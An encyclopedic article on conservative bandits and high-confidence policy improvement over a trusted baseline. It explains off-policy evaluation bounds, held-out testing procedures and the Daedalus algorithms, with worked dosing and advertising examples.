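# Conservative bandits and high-confidence policy improvement over a trusted baseline

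## What it means to improve on a trusted baseline

Conservative bandits and high-confidence policy improvement are two families of reinforcement learning methods for changing a decision rule that already works, called the trusted baseline. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions based on the rewards from earlier actions. Both families let a learner depart from the baseline only when the data support a statistical guarantee that performance will not fall below the baseline's, or will fall by no more than an agreed amount.

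Suppose a hospital doses a drug by a fixed rule, and half the patients recover. Its records suggest that a different rule would do better. If the records are misleading, switching rules will harm patients. Thomas (2015) starts from a similar case, the treatment of a sometimes fatal disease, in the doctoral dissertation *Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Thomas proposes calling a new treatment policy safe to deploy only if it is, with high confidence, at least as good as the current one.

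*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem at a fictional company, Zonlex, whose engineers have spent years refining how its website chooses what to show. The manager suspects that better strategies exist, but finding one means trying strategies that may be worse. Zonlex needs cash and cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point.

### Policies, value and regret

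A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The hospital's dosing rule and the website's way of choosing content are both policies.

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which the learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of actions, called arms. Each arm gives a random reward with an unknown mean, and the learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose. A contextual bandit adds information about the case at hand, such as a patient's age. In both settings, the learner's choices don't affect the situations it faces later. When they do, researchers use a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. One run through the process is a trajectory, and its total reward is its return, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor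 γ between 0 and 1. A policy's value is its expected return.

Regret is the reward lost by not having chosen the best available policy from the start. In one simulated test, Wu and colleagues gave the baseline arm a mean reward of 0.5, one alternative 0.6 and three others 0.4. The baseline gap Δ0, the difference in mean reward between the best arm and the baseline, is then 0.1. Always choosing the baseline is safe, but it loses reward if a better arm exists. In this test it would lead to a regret of 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. Regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds means that the learner is not improving its choices, and good bandit algorithms hold regret to roughly the square root of that number.

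### A lower confidence bound

We can only estimate a policy's true value. A lower confidence bound is a number computed from data that lies below the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted chance of being wrong.

Say the hospital tries a new dose on 50 patients and 30 recover. The observed rate is 0.60 against the baseline's 0.50. For independent outcomes between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound

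observed average − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ),

where n is the number of patients. With δ = 0.05 the formula subtracts 0.17, so the bound is 0.43 and the hospital keeps its old rule. If 120 of 200 patients recover, the observed rate is the same but the formula subtracts only 0.087. The bound is now 0.51, just above the baseline. Small improvements are much harder to establish. An observed rate of 0.51 would need about 15,000 patients to clear 0.50 by this formula.

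The 5% describes the procedure over many repetitions, in which at most one sample in twenty would give a bound above the true rate. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) similarly defines calling a policy safe as stating a belief about it given the observed data, so the same policy may pass on one dataset and fail on another.

The example is also easier than many real cases, because the hospital has already tried the new dose. Often the only evidence comes from records of the old policy. Estimating a new policy's value from such records is called off-policy evaluation.

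### The two forms of guarantee

In the offline form, the learner receives a fixed batch of records, usually collected under the baseline, and proposes a policy. Thomas and colleagues let the user choose a performance floor and a failure probability δ, and require that

P(the algorithm returns a policy whose value is below the floor) ≤ δ.

With the floor set at the baseline's value, this is a guarantee against returning a policy worse than the baseline. The algorithm may also report that it found no solution, in which case the baseline stays in place. An algorithm that always reported this would satisfy the guarantee, so the guarantee does not ensure improvement. In the experiments, the floor was an estimate of the initial policy's performance. If such an estimate is too low, the algorithm can return a policy slightly worse than the baseline without violating the guarantee.

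Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, require the new policy's value to be at least the baseline policy's value minus a margin ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ. A policy can therefore meet the definition of "safe policy improvement" while being slightly worse than the baseline. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the problem in the same way and adds that, because of this slack, "improvement is not necessarily achieved".

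In the online form the learner acts while it learns, and the guarantee covers the learning period too. Write μ0 for the baseline's mean reward. Wu and colleagues require that, for every round t,

total expected reward of the arms played up to round t ≥ (1 − α) · μ0 · t.

The conservative level α is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the learner may lose while it explores. For Zonlex, α is 0.1, so if the baseline earns 0.5 per round, the learner must have earned at least 45 after 100 rounds, compared with the baseline's 50. The algorithms for this setting meet the constraint with probability at least 1 − δ, so δ is the maximum probability of violating it.

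The constraint applies to the running total, so a single round may go badly if earlier rounds have left a surplus, called the exploration budget. It counts the arms' expected rewards, so an unlucky week of actual revenue doesn't violate it. The constraint is demanding because it must hold at every moment. Earlier algorithms by Tor Lattimore, who co-wrote the paper, kept the total above the floor at the end of a planned period but explored too much at the beginning. A guarantee about the end of the period doesn't help a company that runs out of cash in the second month. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes a manager who will shut the learner down once its losses pass a threshold, however good it would eventually have become.

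### What "safe" means here

In this literature, a policy is "safe" if, with high probability, its expected reward is not below the baseline's by more than the agreed margin. Laroche and colleagues call safety "an overloaded term" in reinforcement learning, and other researchers use it for agents that explore hazardous surroundings or that people can interrupt. Thomas notes that control engineers may want a guarantee that a system never enters certain states. A guarantee on expected reward provides none of these things, and a policy that only matches a bad baseline still counts as safe.

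The narrow definition makes the guarantee feasible. An older kind of guarantee, called "probably approximately correct", requires a learner to come close to the best possible policy within a fixed number of steps. Thomas cites one such algorithm that needs about 10^17 time steps for its guarantee on a small grid-shaped test problem. His own methods find a high-confidence improvement on a similar grid after about 1,000. The comparison is uneven because beating a mediocre policy is far easier than approaching the optimum, but the easier task may be the one that matters to someone who already has a working policy.

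Both forms of guarantee also assume that the future resembles the past. If bacteria have become resistant to a drug since the hospital collected its records, a bound computed from those records will be too optimistic, whatever the value of δ.

### Why ordinary learners break the guarantees

Most standard bandit algorithms are optimistic. The best-known, UCB (upper confidence bound), calculates the highest mean reward consistent with the data for each arm and plays the arm with the highest value. An arm with few trials has a wide confidence interval and hence a high upper bound, so UCB keeps playing it until the interval narrows, without considering how it compares with the baseline.

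UCB therefore plays all the arms about equally often early on. In the five-arm example, equal play earns 0.46 a round on average. That is just above the floor of 0.45 set by a conservative level of 0.1, but below the floor of 0.475 set by a level of 0.05. The order of play also matters, because a learner that begins with one of the 0.4 arms breaks either constraint in the first round. This phase can also be long. In the analysis by Wu and colleagues, an inferior arm can be played up to about 4L/Δ² times, where Δ is its shortfall against the best arm and L is a slowly growing logarithmic term. For an arm at 0.4 when the best pays 0.6, that is about 100L plays.

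Simulations by Kazerouni and colleagues support this. They used 100 actions, with the tenth best as the baseline, and counted violations over the first 1,000 rounds. The ordinary optimistic learner broke the constraint in a significant share of those rounds, especially when α was small, while their conservative version never did. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies learners that receive only a user's preference between two options, the kind of feedback developers use to tune language models. In nearly all settings, learners without a constraint fell below the required level in early rounds. Both sets of problems are synthetic, but the violations come from the optimistic rule itself.

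A company could run an ordinary A/B test and confine its experiments to 10% of its traffic, which caps the loss at 10% as long as rewards cannot be negative. Wu and colleagues object that telling apart two nearly equal strategies may take too long, and that stopping early wastes part of the possible gain.

A learner that estimates the value of every policy from offline records and deploys the one with the highest estimate will often pick a policy whose estimate is highest by luck. Suppose the records contain ten unusual doses, each tried on two patients and each with a true recovery rate of 30%. The chance that both patients recover is 9% for a particular dose and 61% for at least one of the ten. That dose then has an estimated recovery rate of 100%, so the learner will choose it over a baseline that is really much better. The lower confidence bound for two recoveries out of two is 13%, so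 a test against the baseline would have rejected the dose.

Laroche and colleagues tested policy learning on a five-by-five grid in which moves go astray a quarter of the time. The baseline policy had a value of 0.4, and the best possible policy had a value of 0.6. They generated a dataset, trained a policy on it, and repeated this 100,000 times. The basic method builds a model of the grid from the observed frequencies and then finds the best policy in that model. It beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy, sometimes even from a very large dataset. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even a large dataset held only one or two examples of them, so a lucky outcome could make a bad action look good in the model. In a simulated helicopter task, a standard neural-network learner did worse than the baseline even on average.

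The plain method does not always fail. When the same researchers collected the grid data with a random policy, which tries everything, the method became safe at 100 trajectories. On a separate set of random problems with a poor baseline, it was among the best methods in both average and worst-case results. The danger is greatest when the baseline is good and rarely departs from its usual actions, which roughly describes most systems that people trust.

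### From conservative policy iteration to baseline bootstrapping

Kakade and Langford (2002) described a similar danger in repeated updates in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Policy iteration estimates the value of each action under the current policy, then switches in every state to the action that looks best. With exact values, the new policy is never worse than the old one. If the estimates are wrong by up to ε, it can be worse by as much as 2γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. On a scale from 0 to 1 with γ = 0.95, an error of 0.01 can lower the policy's value by as much as 0.38.

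Conservative policy iteration changes the policy in small steps. The new policy follows the proposed one with probability w and the current one with probability 1 − w. When w is small, the new policy visits nearly the same states as the current one, where the estimated advantages apply. Let A be the average advantage of the proposed actions over the current policy's, measured in those states, and R the largest possible reward. If A is positive, setting w = (1 − γ)A/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least A²/(8R). With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and A = 0.1, the new policy follows the proposal in one decision out of 400 on average, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. This gain is an average over the states from which the process is restarted. The method needs an accurate estimate of A, which it gets by restarting the process from states drawn at will, and this is possible in a simulator but not in a hospital.

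Later methods pursued the same aim by different means. Thomas and colleagues observed in 2015 that the 2002 analysis was never meant as a practical guarantee, and found that on their own small grid it needed more trajectories than their plots covered before it changed anything. They used a statistical test on held-out records instead. Wu and colleagues brought the baseline constraint to online learning in 2016, and Kazerouni and colleagues extended it to contextual decisions the same year. In 2017 Laroche and colleagues introduced baseline bootstrapping, which copies the baseline's action probabilities wherever data are scarce. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that after more than twenty years, conservative policy iteration, the oldest branch, still had no version that kept its step-by-step guarantee when a fitted function, such as a neural network, replaced an exact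 table of values. Deferring to the baseline has meanwhile spread to treatment rules learned from medical or marketing data. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), Sawarni, Jin and colleagues find a set of policies that all look nearly optimal and let the learned rule abstain where they disagree, leaving those cases to an expert or a trusted default.

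## Bounding the value of a policy that has never been run

In off-policy evaluation, the records show the results of the baseline's choices, but the candidate would choose differently. Most methods start from importance sampling, which gives more weight to the records that the candidate would have been more likely to produce than the baseline was.

### Importance weights

Suppose the hospital's rule gives a high dose to a random half of its patients and a low dose to the rest, and 60% of the high-dose patients and 40% of the low-dose patients recover. A candidate policy would give the high dose to 90% of patients. Each high-dose record gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each low-dose record a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted average is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.58, which is the recovery rate the candidate would achieve.

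The same calculation works for tasks with many steps. Let π0(a|s) be the probability that the baseline takes action a in state s, and π(a|s) the candidate's probability. The probability of a whole trajectory τ is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Both policies face the same environment, so the transition probabilities cancel when we divide the candidate's probability of the trajectory, P(τ), by the baseline's, P0(τ). That leaves a weight that depends only on the two policies:

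w(τ) = P(τ)/P0(τ) = π(a1|s1)/π0(a1|s1) × … × π(aT|sT)/π0(aT|sT).

Multiplying the trajectory's return R(τ) by this weight gives the importance-weighted return. Its average over the baseline's trajectories is

Σ P0(τ) · w(τ) · R(τ) = Σ P(τ) · R(τ),

and the right-hand side is the candidate's value. The estimate is therefore unbiased, and it needs no model of the environment. It does need the baseline's action probabilities, which a hospital doesn't have if its doctors chose doses by their own judgement.

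The derivation also assumes that the baseline gives a positive probability to every action the candidate might take. If it doesn't, some of the candidate's trajectories can never appear in the records, and the sum leaves them out. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that the estimate is then too low on average, provided that returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the candidate gave 30% of patients a third dose that the hospital had never used, all of those patients would count as failures in the estimate. The lower bound is still valid, but it may be too low to be useful. Without the rescaling, leaving out trajectories with negative returns would push the estimate up. However, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that evaluating a policy requires data only along that policy's own trajectories, whereas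 finding the best policy requires data about the best one.

### Why long tasks are hard

Now suppose the hospital chooses a dose on each of ten days, still at random, and the candidate still chooses the high dose with probability 0.9. A course with ten high doses has weight 1.8^10, about 357. The baseline produces such a course once in 1,024 times, and the candidate produces it 35% of the time. A typical record, with five high and five low doses, has weight only 0.006. If all courses have similar returns, about 93% of the estimate comes, on average, from the 5.5% of records with eight or more high doses.

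The average weight is always 1, but the mean squared weight grows with every step. It is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64 for one day, 1.64^10 or about 141 for ten days, and nearly 20,000 for twenty. If every return were 1, the variance of the weighted returns would be the mean squared weight minus 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would then take about 1.4 million ten-day records or 198 million twenty-day records. Running the candidate itself would take at most 2,500 records. Researchers call this exponential growth the "curse of horizon", a term used in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020).

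The mean squared weight grows faster the more the two policies differ. If the candidate chose the high dose with probability 0.6, it would be 1.04 for one day and only about 1.5 over ten days. Baseline records can therefore be good evidence about a small policy change but almost useless for a large one.

Large weights damage the lower bound even more than the estimate. When values can reach 357 instead of 1, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 357 times as much from the estimate. With 10,000 ten-day records and δ = 0.05, it subtracts about 4.4, so even a perfect candidate with a value of 1 would get a lower bound of about −3.4.

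### Three ways to bound the mean

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh dealt with the extreme weights by cutting them off. They replace each importance-weighted return X with Y = min(X, c), where c is a chosen cut-off. This can only lower the mean, so any lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on the candidate's value. They then apply the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the variance observed in the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ,

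value ≥ average of Y − √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where s² is the sample variance of Y and n the number of trajectories. The range c appears directly only in the last term, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while Hoeffding's inequality multiplies the range by a term that shrinks like 1/√n. Having to estimate the variance costs little, according to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025).

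A high cut-off makes the last term large, while a low one discards real value. In the ten-day example, if there are 10,000 records, every return is 1, and each weight appears as often as expected, the bound with no cut-off is 0.37. A cut-off of 40 lowers the average from 1 to 0.69 but reduces the two penalties from a total of 0.63 to 0.15, which raises the bound to 0.54. The cut-off must not depend on the records used for the bound, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also states. Otherwise an analyst could keep trying values of c until the bound looked good by chance. Thomas and colleagues choose c using one twentieth of the trajectories and compute the bound on the rest.

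They tested the bound on the mountain car problem, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Over 20 steps, a single weighted return could exceed a billion, although the largest among 100,000 trajectories was about 316. The average was 0.191. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million, and the empirical Bernstein inequality without a cut-off gave −129,703. The version with a cut-off of around 100 gave 0.154.

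Even this bound needs a lot of data when the improvement is small. In a simulator built from a large company's web traffic, the existing policy for choosing advertisements earned 0.0765 clicks per 20-step trajectory and a candidate earned 0.086, an improvement of 12%. It took two million trajectories to get a 95% lower bound of 0.077 for the candidate, just above the existing policy's value, and five million to raise the bound to 0.080.

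In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues compared this inequality with two methods that give tighter bounds but rely on approximations. Student's t-test uses

average of X − t · s/√n,

where s is the sample standard deviation of X and t is about 1.645 for large samples at δ = 0.05. It treats the sample average as normally distributed, which is approximately true when n is large enough. In the ten-day example it would give a bound of 0.81, compared with 0.54 from the truncated inequality.

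The other method is the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap. It resamples the records with replacement 2,000 times and computes the average of each resample. It then takes the bound from the lower end of those averages, after correcting for bias and skew. The method assumes that resampling the existing records resembles collecting new ones.

To compare error rates, they drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail, and computed 95% lower bounds on its mean. A bound at that level may exceed the true mean in up to 5% of trials. The truncated inequality's bound never did in 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate was below 5% with small samples and approached 5% as they grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. The inequality is therefore stricter than it needs to be, and so it needs more data.

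This test was easier than many real problems. The standard deviation of that gamma distribution is about 0.7 times its mean, while in the ten-day example it is nearly 12 times the mean. A sample of 100 ten-day records would miss the largest weight 91% of the time, and resampling cannot recover a missing value. With non-negative returns, missing the largest values usually makes the bound too low, which is the safe direction, but neither the t-test nor the bootstrap guarantees this, so Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use them "semi-safe". They argue that the normal approximation may still be a smaller error than the assumption, made by all three bounds, that the environment does not change.

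### Bounds from betting

More recent bounds are tighter and keep the guarantee for finite samples. They test each possible value m with an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money. Before each record, the gambler stakes a fraction b of the current wealth, and the record multiplies the stake by X/m. After n records the gambler has

(1 − b + b·X1/m) × … × (1 − b + b·Xn/m).

If the candidate's true value is m or less, X/m averages at most 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money. The gambler starts with one unit and can't go below zero, so the probability that the wealth reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, a gambler who reaches 20 units has ruled out m at 95% confidence. The lower bound is the smallest m that the gambler fails to rule out.

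*Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) applies this to importance-weighted rewards and spreads the gambler's money over all possible fractions b. The resulting bound needs no cut-off and no upper limit on the weights. The paper proves that the bound's distance from the true value shrinks roughly in proportion to the standard deviation of the weighted rewards divided by √n. Earlier bounds for unlimited weights either had no such guarantee or depended on the mean square, which is larger than the variance. For the ten-day example, the simpler of the paper's two versions gives a bound of about 0.66, compared with 0.54 from the truncated inequality.

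The experiments used single-step decisions built from three classification datasets. Each method chose the policy with the highest lower bound from 48 candidates. The betting bound was the best or statistically tied with the best in all nine comparisons, but its lead was modest. With 1% of one dataset, the policies it chose improved on a simple learner by 44.0%, compared with 41.3% for the empirical Bernstein bound. With all of another dataset, the improvement was 16.4% for the betting bound and 17.7% for the empirical Bernstein bound. A tighter bound does not necessarily lead to a better choice, because the choice depends only on how the bounds rank the candidates.

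Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, improve the betting strategy for samples of a fixed size. Their gambler bets according to how many records remain and how much more money is needed, and stops on reaching the target. They prove that the ratio of the resulting interval's width to the best possible width approaches 1 as the sample grows. In one of their simulations, the t-test gave shorter intervals, but these contained the true mean significantly less often than claimed. Their method requires values between 0 and 1, so importance-weighted returns would first need a cut-off and rescaling. Related bounds, including those in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026), hold at every sample size at once.

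Better inequalities can remove most of the penalty for the range of the weights but leave the variance unchanged, so the standard error with 10,000 ten-day records is still about 0.12. Larger gains require estimates that vary less, and these need further assumptions.

### Self-normalised weights

A simple way to reduce the variance is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

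estimate = Σ wR / Σ w.

The weighted importance sampling estimate is a weighted average of observed returns, so it always stays within their range, but it is biased. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is the return the baseline obtained. As records accumulate, the estimate moves from the baseline's value towards the candidate's.

*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) explains the estimate's precision using the effective sample size, the number of records from the candidate itself that would be equally informative. This is roughly n divided by the mean squared weight. In the example, 10,000 ten-day records are about as informative as 71 records from the candidate, and 10,000 twenty-day records are no more informative than one.

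Their lower bound subtracts an allowance for variance from the estimate and multiplies the result by a factor between 0 and 1 that falls as the two policies diverge. It then subtracts a smaller term for the variation between cases. The guarantee holds for finite samples, but it covers only single-step decisions with known baseline probabilities. It also assumes that in each situation exactly one action earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, which fits classification, where one label is correct, but not a medical trial in which a patient might recover on either dose.

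### Density ratios

The weights become extreme because they multiply one ratio per step. But a policy's value depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each state. It is therefore enough to weight each single step by

(how often the candidate visits this state and takes this action) / (how often the records contain them).

*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) estimates this quantity, called a density ratio, from the requirement that the candidate's visits to each state match the rate at which its own actions lead there. The method does not require the baseline's action probabilities. To get an interval, it finds the candidate's lowest and highest values across all slight reweightings of the dataset.

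The method assumes that the steps in the data are independent draws, or come from a process in which the influence of the starting point fades quickly. It also assumes that the functions used in the calculation can represent the candidate's action values. The 95% confidence level holds only in the limit of a large dataset. Dai and colleagues also derived a finite-sample version, but found that it could be too conservative and tested the large-sample version instead.

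On two small simulated tasks, CoinDICE's intervals were narrower than those from the Bernstein inequality, the t-test and the bootstrap, and their coverage (how often they contained the true value) was closer to the intended level. On a simulated robot arm with a neural network, their coverage got worse. In that test the "true" value was the median estimate of many networks trained on recorded data, so the test could not detect errors the networks shared.

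Wang, Gao and Zha object that the independence assumption generally fails in practice, because logs often contain only a few trajectories and the steps within each one depend on each other. They add that CoinDICE's optimisation may not find the true minimum and maximum. Their method computes the worst result over every environment within a set distance of the observed behaviour. It allows dependent steps and can account for some change in the environment after deployment, but it still assumes a finite number of states and a baseline that takes every action in every state.

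### Learned models

Another option is to fit a model of the environment to the records and run the candidate inside it. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) repeats this on resampled datasets to obtain a bootstrap lower bound. The model can be wrong where the records contain no example of an action in some state, because the analyst must assume what would happen. It can also be wrong because the true environment lies outside the class of models considered, and collecting more data does not remove that error.

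A doubly robust estimator uses the model more cautiously. For a single decision it is

model's prediction for the candidate + w × (observed reward − model's prediction for the action taken).

The second term is small when the model is accurate, so large weights do less damage, and it corrects the model's error on average when the model is wrong. Even a perfect model doesn't fully remove the effect of large weights, because in the large-sample formula given in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the squared weights still multiply the randomness of the rewards.

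Hanna and colleagues tested both approaches on mountain car and on a task where an agent must avoid cliffs, using self-normalised weights in the doubly robust version. Given a suitable model, both reached a tight lower bound with less data than bootstrap methods based on importance sampling alone. Their error rates were roughly the intended 5% or lower, except with extremely few trajectories. When the researchers deliberately used the wrong class of models for the cliff task, the purely model-based bound settled well below the true value. They warn that a different modelling mistake could have put the bound above the true value, which would be unsafe.

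They recommend the doubly robust method when the model's quality is unknown, and the truncated inequality when the guarantee must be strict and there is enough data. A learned model may be the only option when nobody knows the baseline's probabilities. They also recommend a learned model for a candidate that always takes the same action in a given state. If the candidate in the ten-day example always gave the high dose, 1,023 out of 1,024 records would have a weight of zero.

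Researchers have recently tried to get more from small datasets. *PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to build confidence intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic data. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) estimate a model and use it to generate artificial datasets, which can combine fragments of different trajectories. Older bootstraps resample the recorded trajectories instead. Wang, Li and colleagues assume that the baseline has some chance of taking every relevant action at every step, and they prove that the intervals' coverage approaches the intended level as the dataset grows.

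In a simulated task with two states, the new method's 95% intervals had an average width of 1.36 with 100 trajectories, compared with 1.53 for resampling whole trajectories and 1.77 for resampling single steps. All three methods' intervals contained the true value in 92% or 93% of trials. The new method did worse on a cliff-walking task, where its 95% intervals from 50 trajectories contained the true value in only 72% of trials, compared with 93% for resampling whole trajectories. With 100 trajectories, the figures were 86% and 99%. The new method reached 95% with 500 trajectories, but by then its intervals were about as wide as those of the older methods.

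## Choosing a candidate and testing it on held-out data

A 95% lower confidence bound is too high in at most 5% of samples, but only if the policy was chosen before anyone looked at the sample. Suppose the hospital has two new dosing rules, both slightly worse than its current one, and tests both on all its records. Each test has up to a 5% chance of wrongly passing its rule, so the chance of passing at least one bad rule can be as high as 10%, or 2δ. If the errors are independent, that chance can reach 9.75% for two bad rules and 99.4% for 100. A computer search that compares thousands of rules and picks the one with the best result tends to pick a rule whose bound is too high.

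Thomas and colleagues avoid this problem in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* by testing a single candidate on records that had no part in choosing it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the recorded trajectories into a training set, with one fifth of them, and a test set, with the other four fifths.
2. Search for one candidate policy using only the training set.
3. Compute the candidate's lower confidence bound from the test set, using the truncated inequality, the t-test or the bootstrap.
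4. If the bound is at or above the floor, return the candidate. Otherwise report "no solution found" and keep the baseline.

Once the search has finished, the candidate is fixed and the test records are independent of it. If the candidate's true value is below the floor, the bound will reach the floor with probability at most δ. This holds for every candidate the search could have produced, so the whole procedure also has an error rate of at most δ. The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the search, and a poor search only makes "no solution found" more likely.

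Setting aside a fifth of the records for the search weakens the test only slightly. With the t-test, the amount subtracted from the estimate is proportional to 1/√n, so testing on the remaining four fifths increases it by 12%. The alternative is to test every candidate on all the records, at a level of δ divided by the number of candidates. For δ = 0.05, that increases the subtraction by 19% with two candidates and by 57% with ten. The split does more harm to the search, which has only a fifth of the data.

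Sometimes a third data set is needed. Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, in *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, learned policies for choosing offers on two banks' websites. The banks had shown some visitors random offers and the rest offers from a targeting system. They trained on the far more numerous records from the targeting system and kept the random ones for evaluation. Their learning method produced a new policy at each iteration, and later policies were not always better, so they computed a lower bound for each one on a validation set and kept the policy with the highest bound. The highest of many bounds is likely to be too high, so they computed the final bound on a third group of visitors.

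### Searching for a candidate that will pass

Any learning method can supply the candidate, but one that ignores the coming test may propose a policy with little chance of passing. Thomas and colleagues give each policy this score instead:

- If its predicted lower bound is at or above the floor, the score is its estimated value.
- If its predicted lower bound is below the floor, the score is that predicted bound.

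The estimated value and the predicted bound are both calculated from the training set. The estimated value uses self-normalised weights. With the t-test, the predicted bound combines the average and standard deviation of the training set's importance-weighted returns with the number of trajectories in the test set.

Suppose there are 200 training and 800 test trajectories and the floor is 0.50. The search compares three policies:

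| Policy | Estimated value | Standard deviation | Predicted bound | Score | Chance of passing | Estimated gain × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 2.0 | 0.504 | 0.62 | 52% | 0.063 |
| B | 0.70 | 5.0 | 0.409 | 0.409 | 30% | 0.061 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.8 | 0.534 | 0.58 | 88% | 0.071 |

Policy B has the highest estimate, but its returns vary so much that its predicted bound is below the floor. Policy A has the highest score, so it becomes the candidate. If no policy had a high enough predicted bound, the score would still lead the search towards the policy closest to passing.

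Policy A is risky, however, because its predicted bound is barely above the floor. Even if the training estimates are exactly right, it will fail the test almost half the time. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each policy's estimated gain by its estimated chance of passing, as in the last column. This rule would choose policy C, which offers a smaller gain but is much more likely to pass.

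### Limiting the distance from the baseline

With few trajectories, either rule can overfit. The search finds a policy that suits the accidents of the training set, so it seems certain to pass and then fails. Thomas and colleagues limit this by searching only mixtures of the form

(1 − λ) × baseline + λ × new policy,

where λ is between 0 and 1. If the baseline takes an action 40% of the time and λ is 0.5, the mixture must take it between 20% and 70% of the time. Conservative policy iteration uses the same kind of mixture, but it calculates the weight from a formula. Here, cross-validation chooses it. For each value of λ, the algorithm divides the training set into up to 20 parts, searches for a policy using all but one part, and scores the result on the part left out. It repeats this for every part and keeps the λ with the highest average score. It then searches the whole training set with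 that λ.

Mixing also makes the test easier to pass. In the ten-day dosing example, mixing the candidate equally with the baseline lowers the probability of a high dose from 0.9 to 0.7 and the mean squared weight from about 141 to 4.4. However, the possible improvement is smaller because the mixture still follows the baseline half the time.

Thomas and colleagues tested the procedure on the mountain car problem with δ = 0.05. The strict version, which uses the truncated inequality, needed 900 trajectories to improve the policy without cross-validation and 400 with it. With 50 trajectories, it never changed the policy. The t-test version needed less data, and the bootstrap version needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, all three versions found an optimal policy.

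### Daedalus

The same researchers also run the procedure in a loop, which they call Daedalus. It keeps a list of approved policies that at first contains only the baseline. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the approved policy with the highest estimated value for a set number of trajectories.
2. Add one fifth of the new trajectories to the training set and the rest to the test set.
3. Search for a candidate and test it as before.
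4. If it passes and has a higher estimated value than every approved policy, add it to the list and empty the test set.

In the experiments, the floor did not rise as the policy improved. A later policy could therefore be worse than the one it replaced without breaking the guarantee, as long as it stayed above the original floor. Users can raise the floor after each success, but this makes each later test harder to pass.

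Daedalus empties the test set because old test records can influence later candidates. The test result on those records determined which policy ran next, that policy generated new training data, and Daedalus uses those data to choose the next candidate. Testing the new candidate on the old records would be a mild form of choosing and testing a candidate on the same data.

In each round, the probability of approving a policy below the floor is at most δ. The 2015 paper also stated that the probability of approving at least one such policy over k rounds was at most 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ, or 1 if kδ is larger. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 50% after ten rounds, and after twenty there is no guarantee. If the rounds were independent, the bound would be 1 − (1 − δ)^k, which is 40% after ten rounds and 64% after twenty. But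 the rounds share training data, and Thomas left open whether this lower bound still holds. Keeping the total risk to 5% requires dividing it among the rounds, which makes every test stricter.

### Reusing the test data

A variant called Daedalus2 never empties the test set, so the set grows in every round, which tightens the bounds. Daedalus must start collecting test data again after each success. Daedalus2 also uses the test records to help decide which approved policy to run.

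In exchange, Daedalus2 gives up the guarantee for each round. Once a test result has affected later candidates, the importance-weighted returns in the old test records may no longer be unbiased estimates of a new candidate's value. With the truncated inequality, the guarantee holds only until the first change of policy, because up to then the baseline has generated all the data.

Thomas and colleagues recommend Daedalus2 anyway. They argue that old records have only a small influence on new candidates, and that the truncated inequality is conservative enough to more than offset the error. The argument is less convincing for the bootstrap, which has no such margin.

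Daedalus2 was tested on mountain car, a simulated advertising task based on data from a Fortune 20 company, and a four-by-four grid in which each move subtracts one point and a run lasts at most ten steps. The bootstrap version performed best and improved the policy with as few as 50 trajectories. With 50, the split leaves only 40 for the test, so the result depends heavily on the bootstrap's approximation.

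Repeated updates also used the data better than a single large one. On mountain car, with returns scaled from 0 to 1, a single batch of 200 trajectories produced policies with an average return of about 0.6 when the bound came from the t-test or the bootstrap. Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86 with the same number of trajectories. Its later trajectories came from better policies, so they were more informative about policies that were better still.

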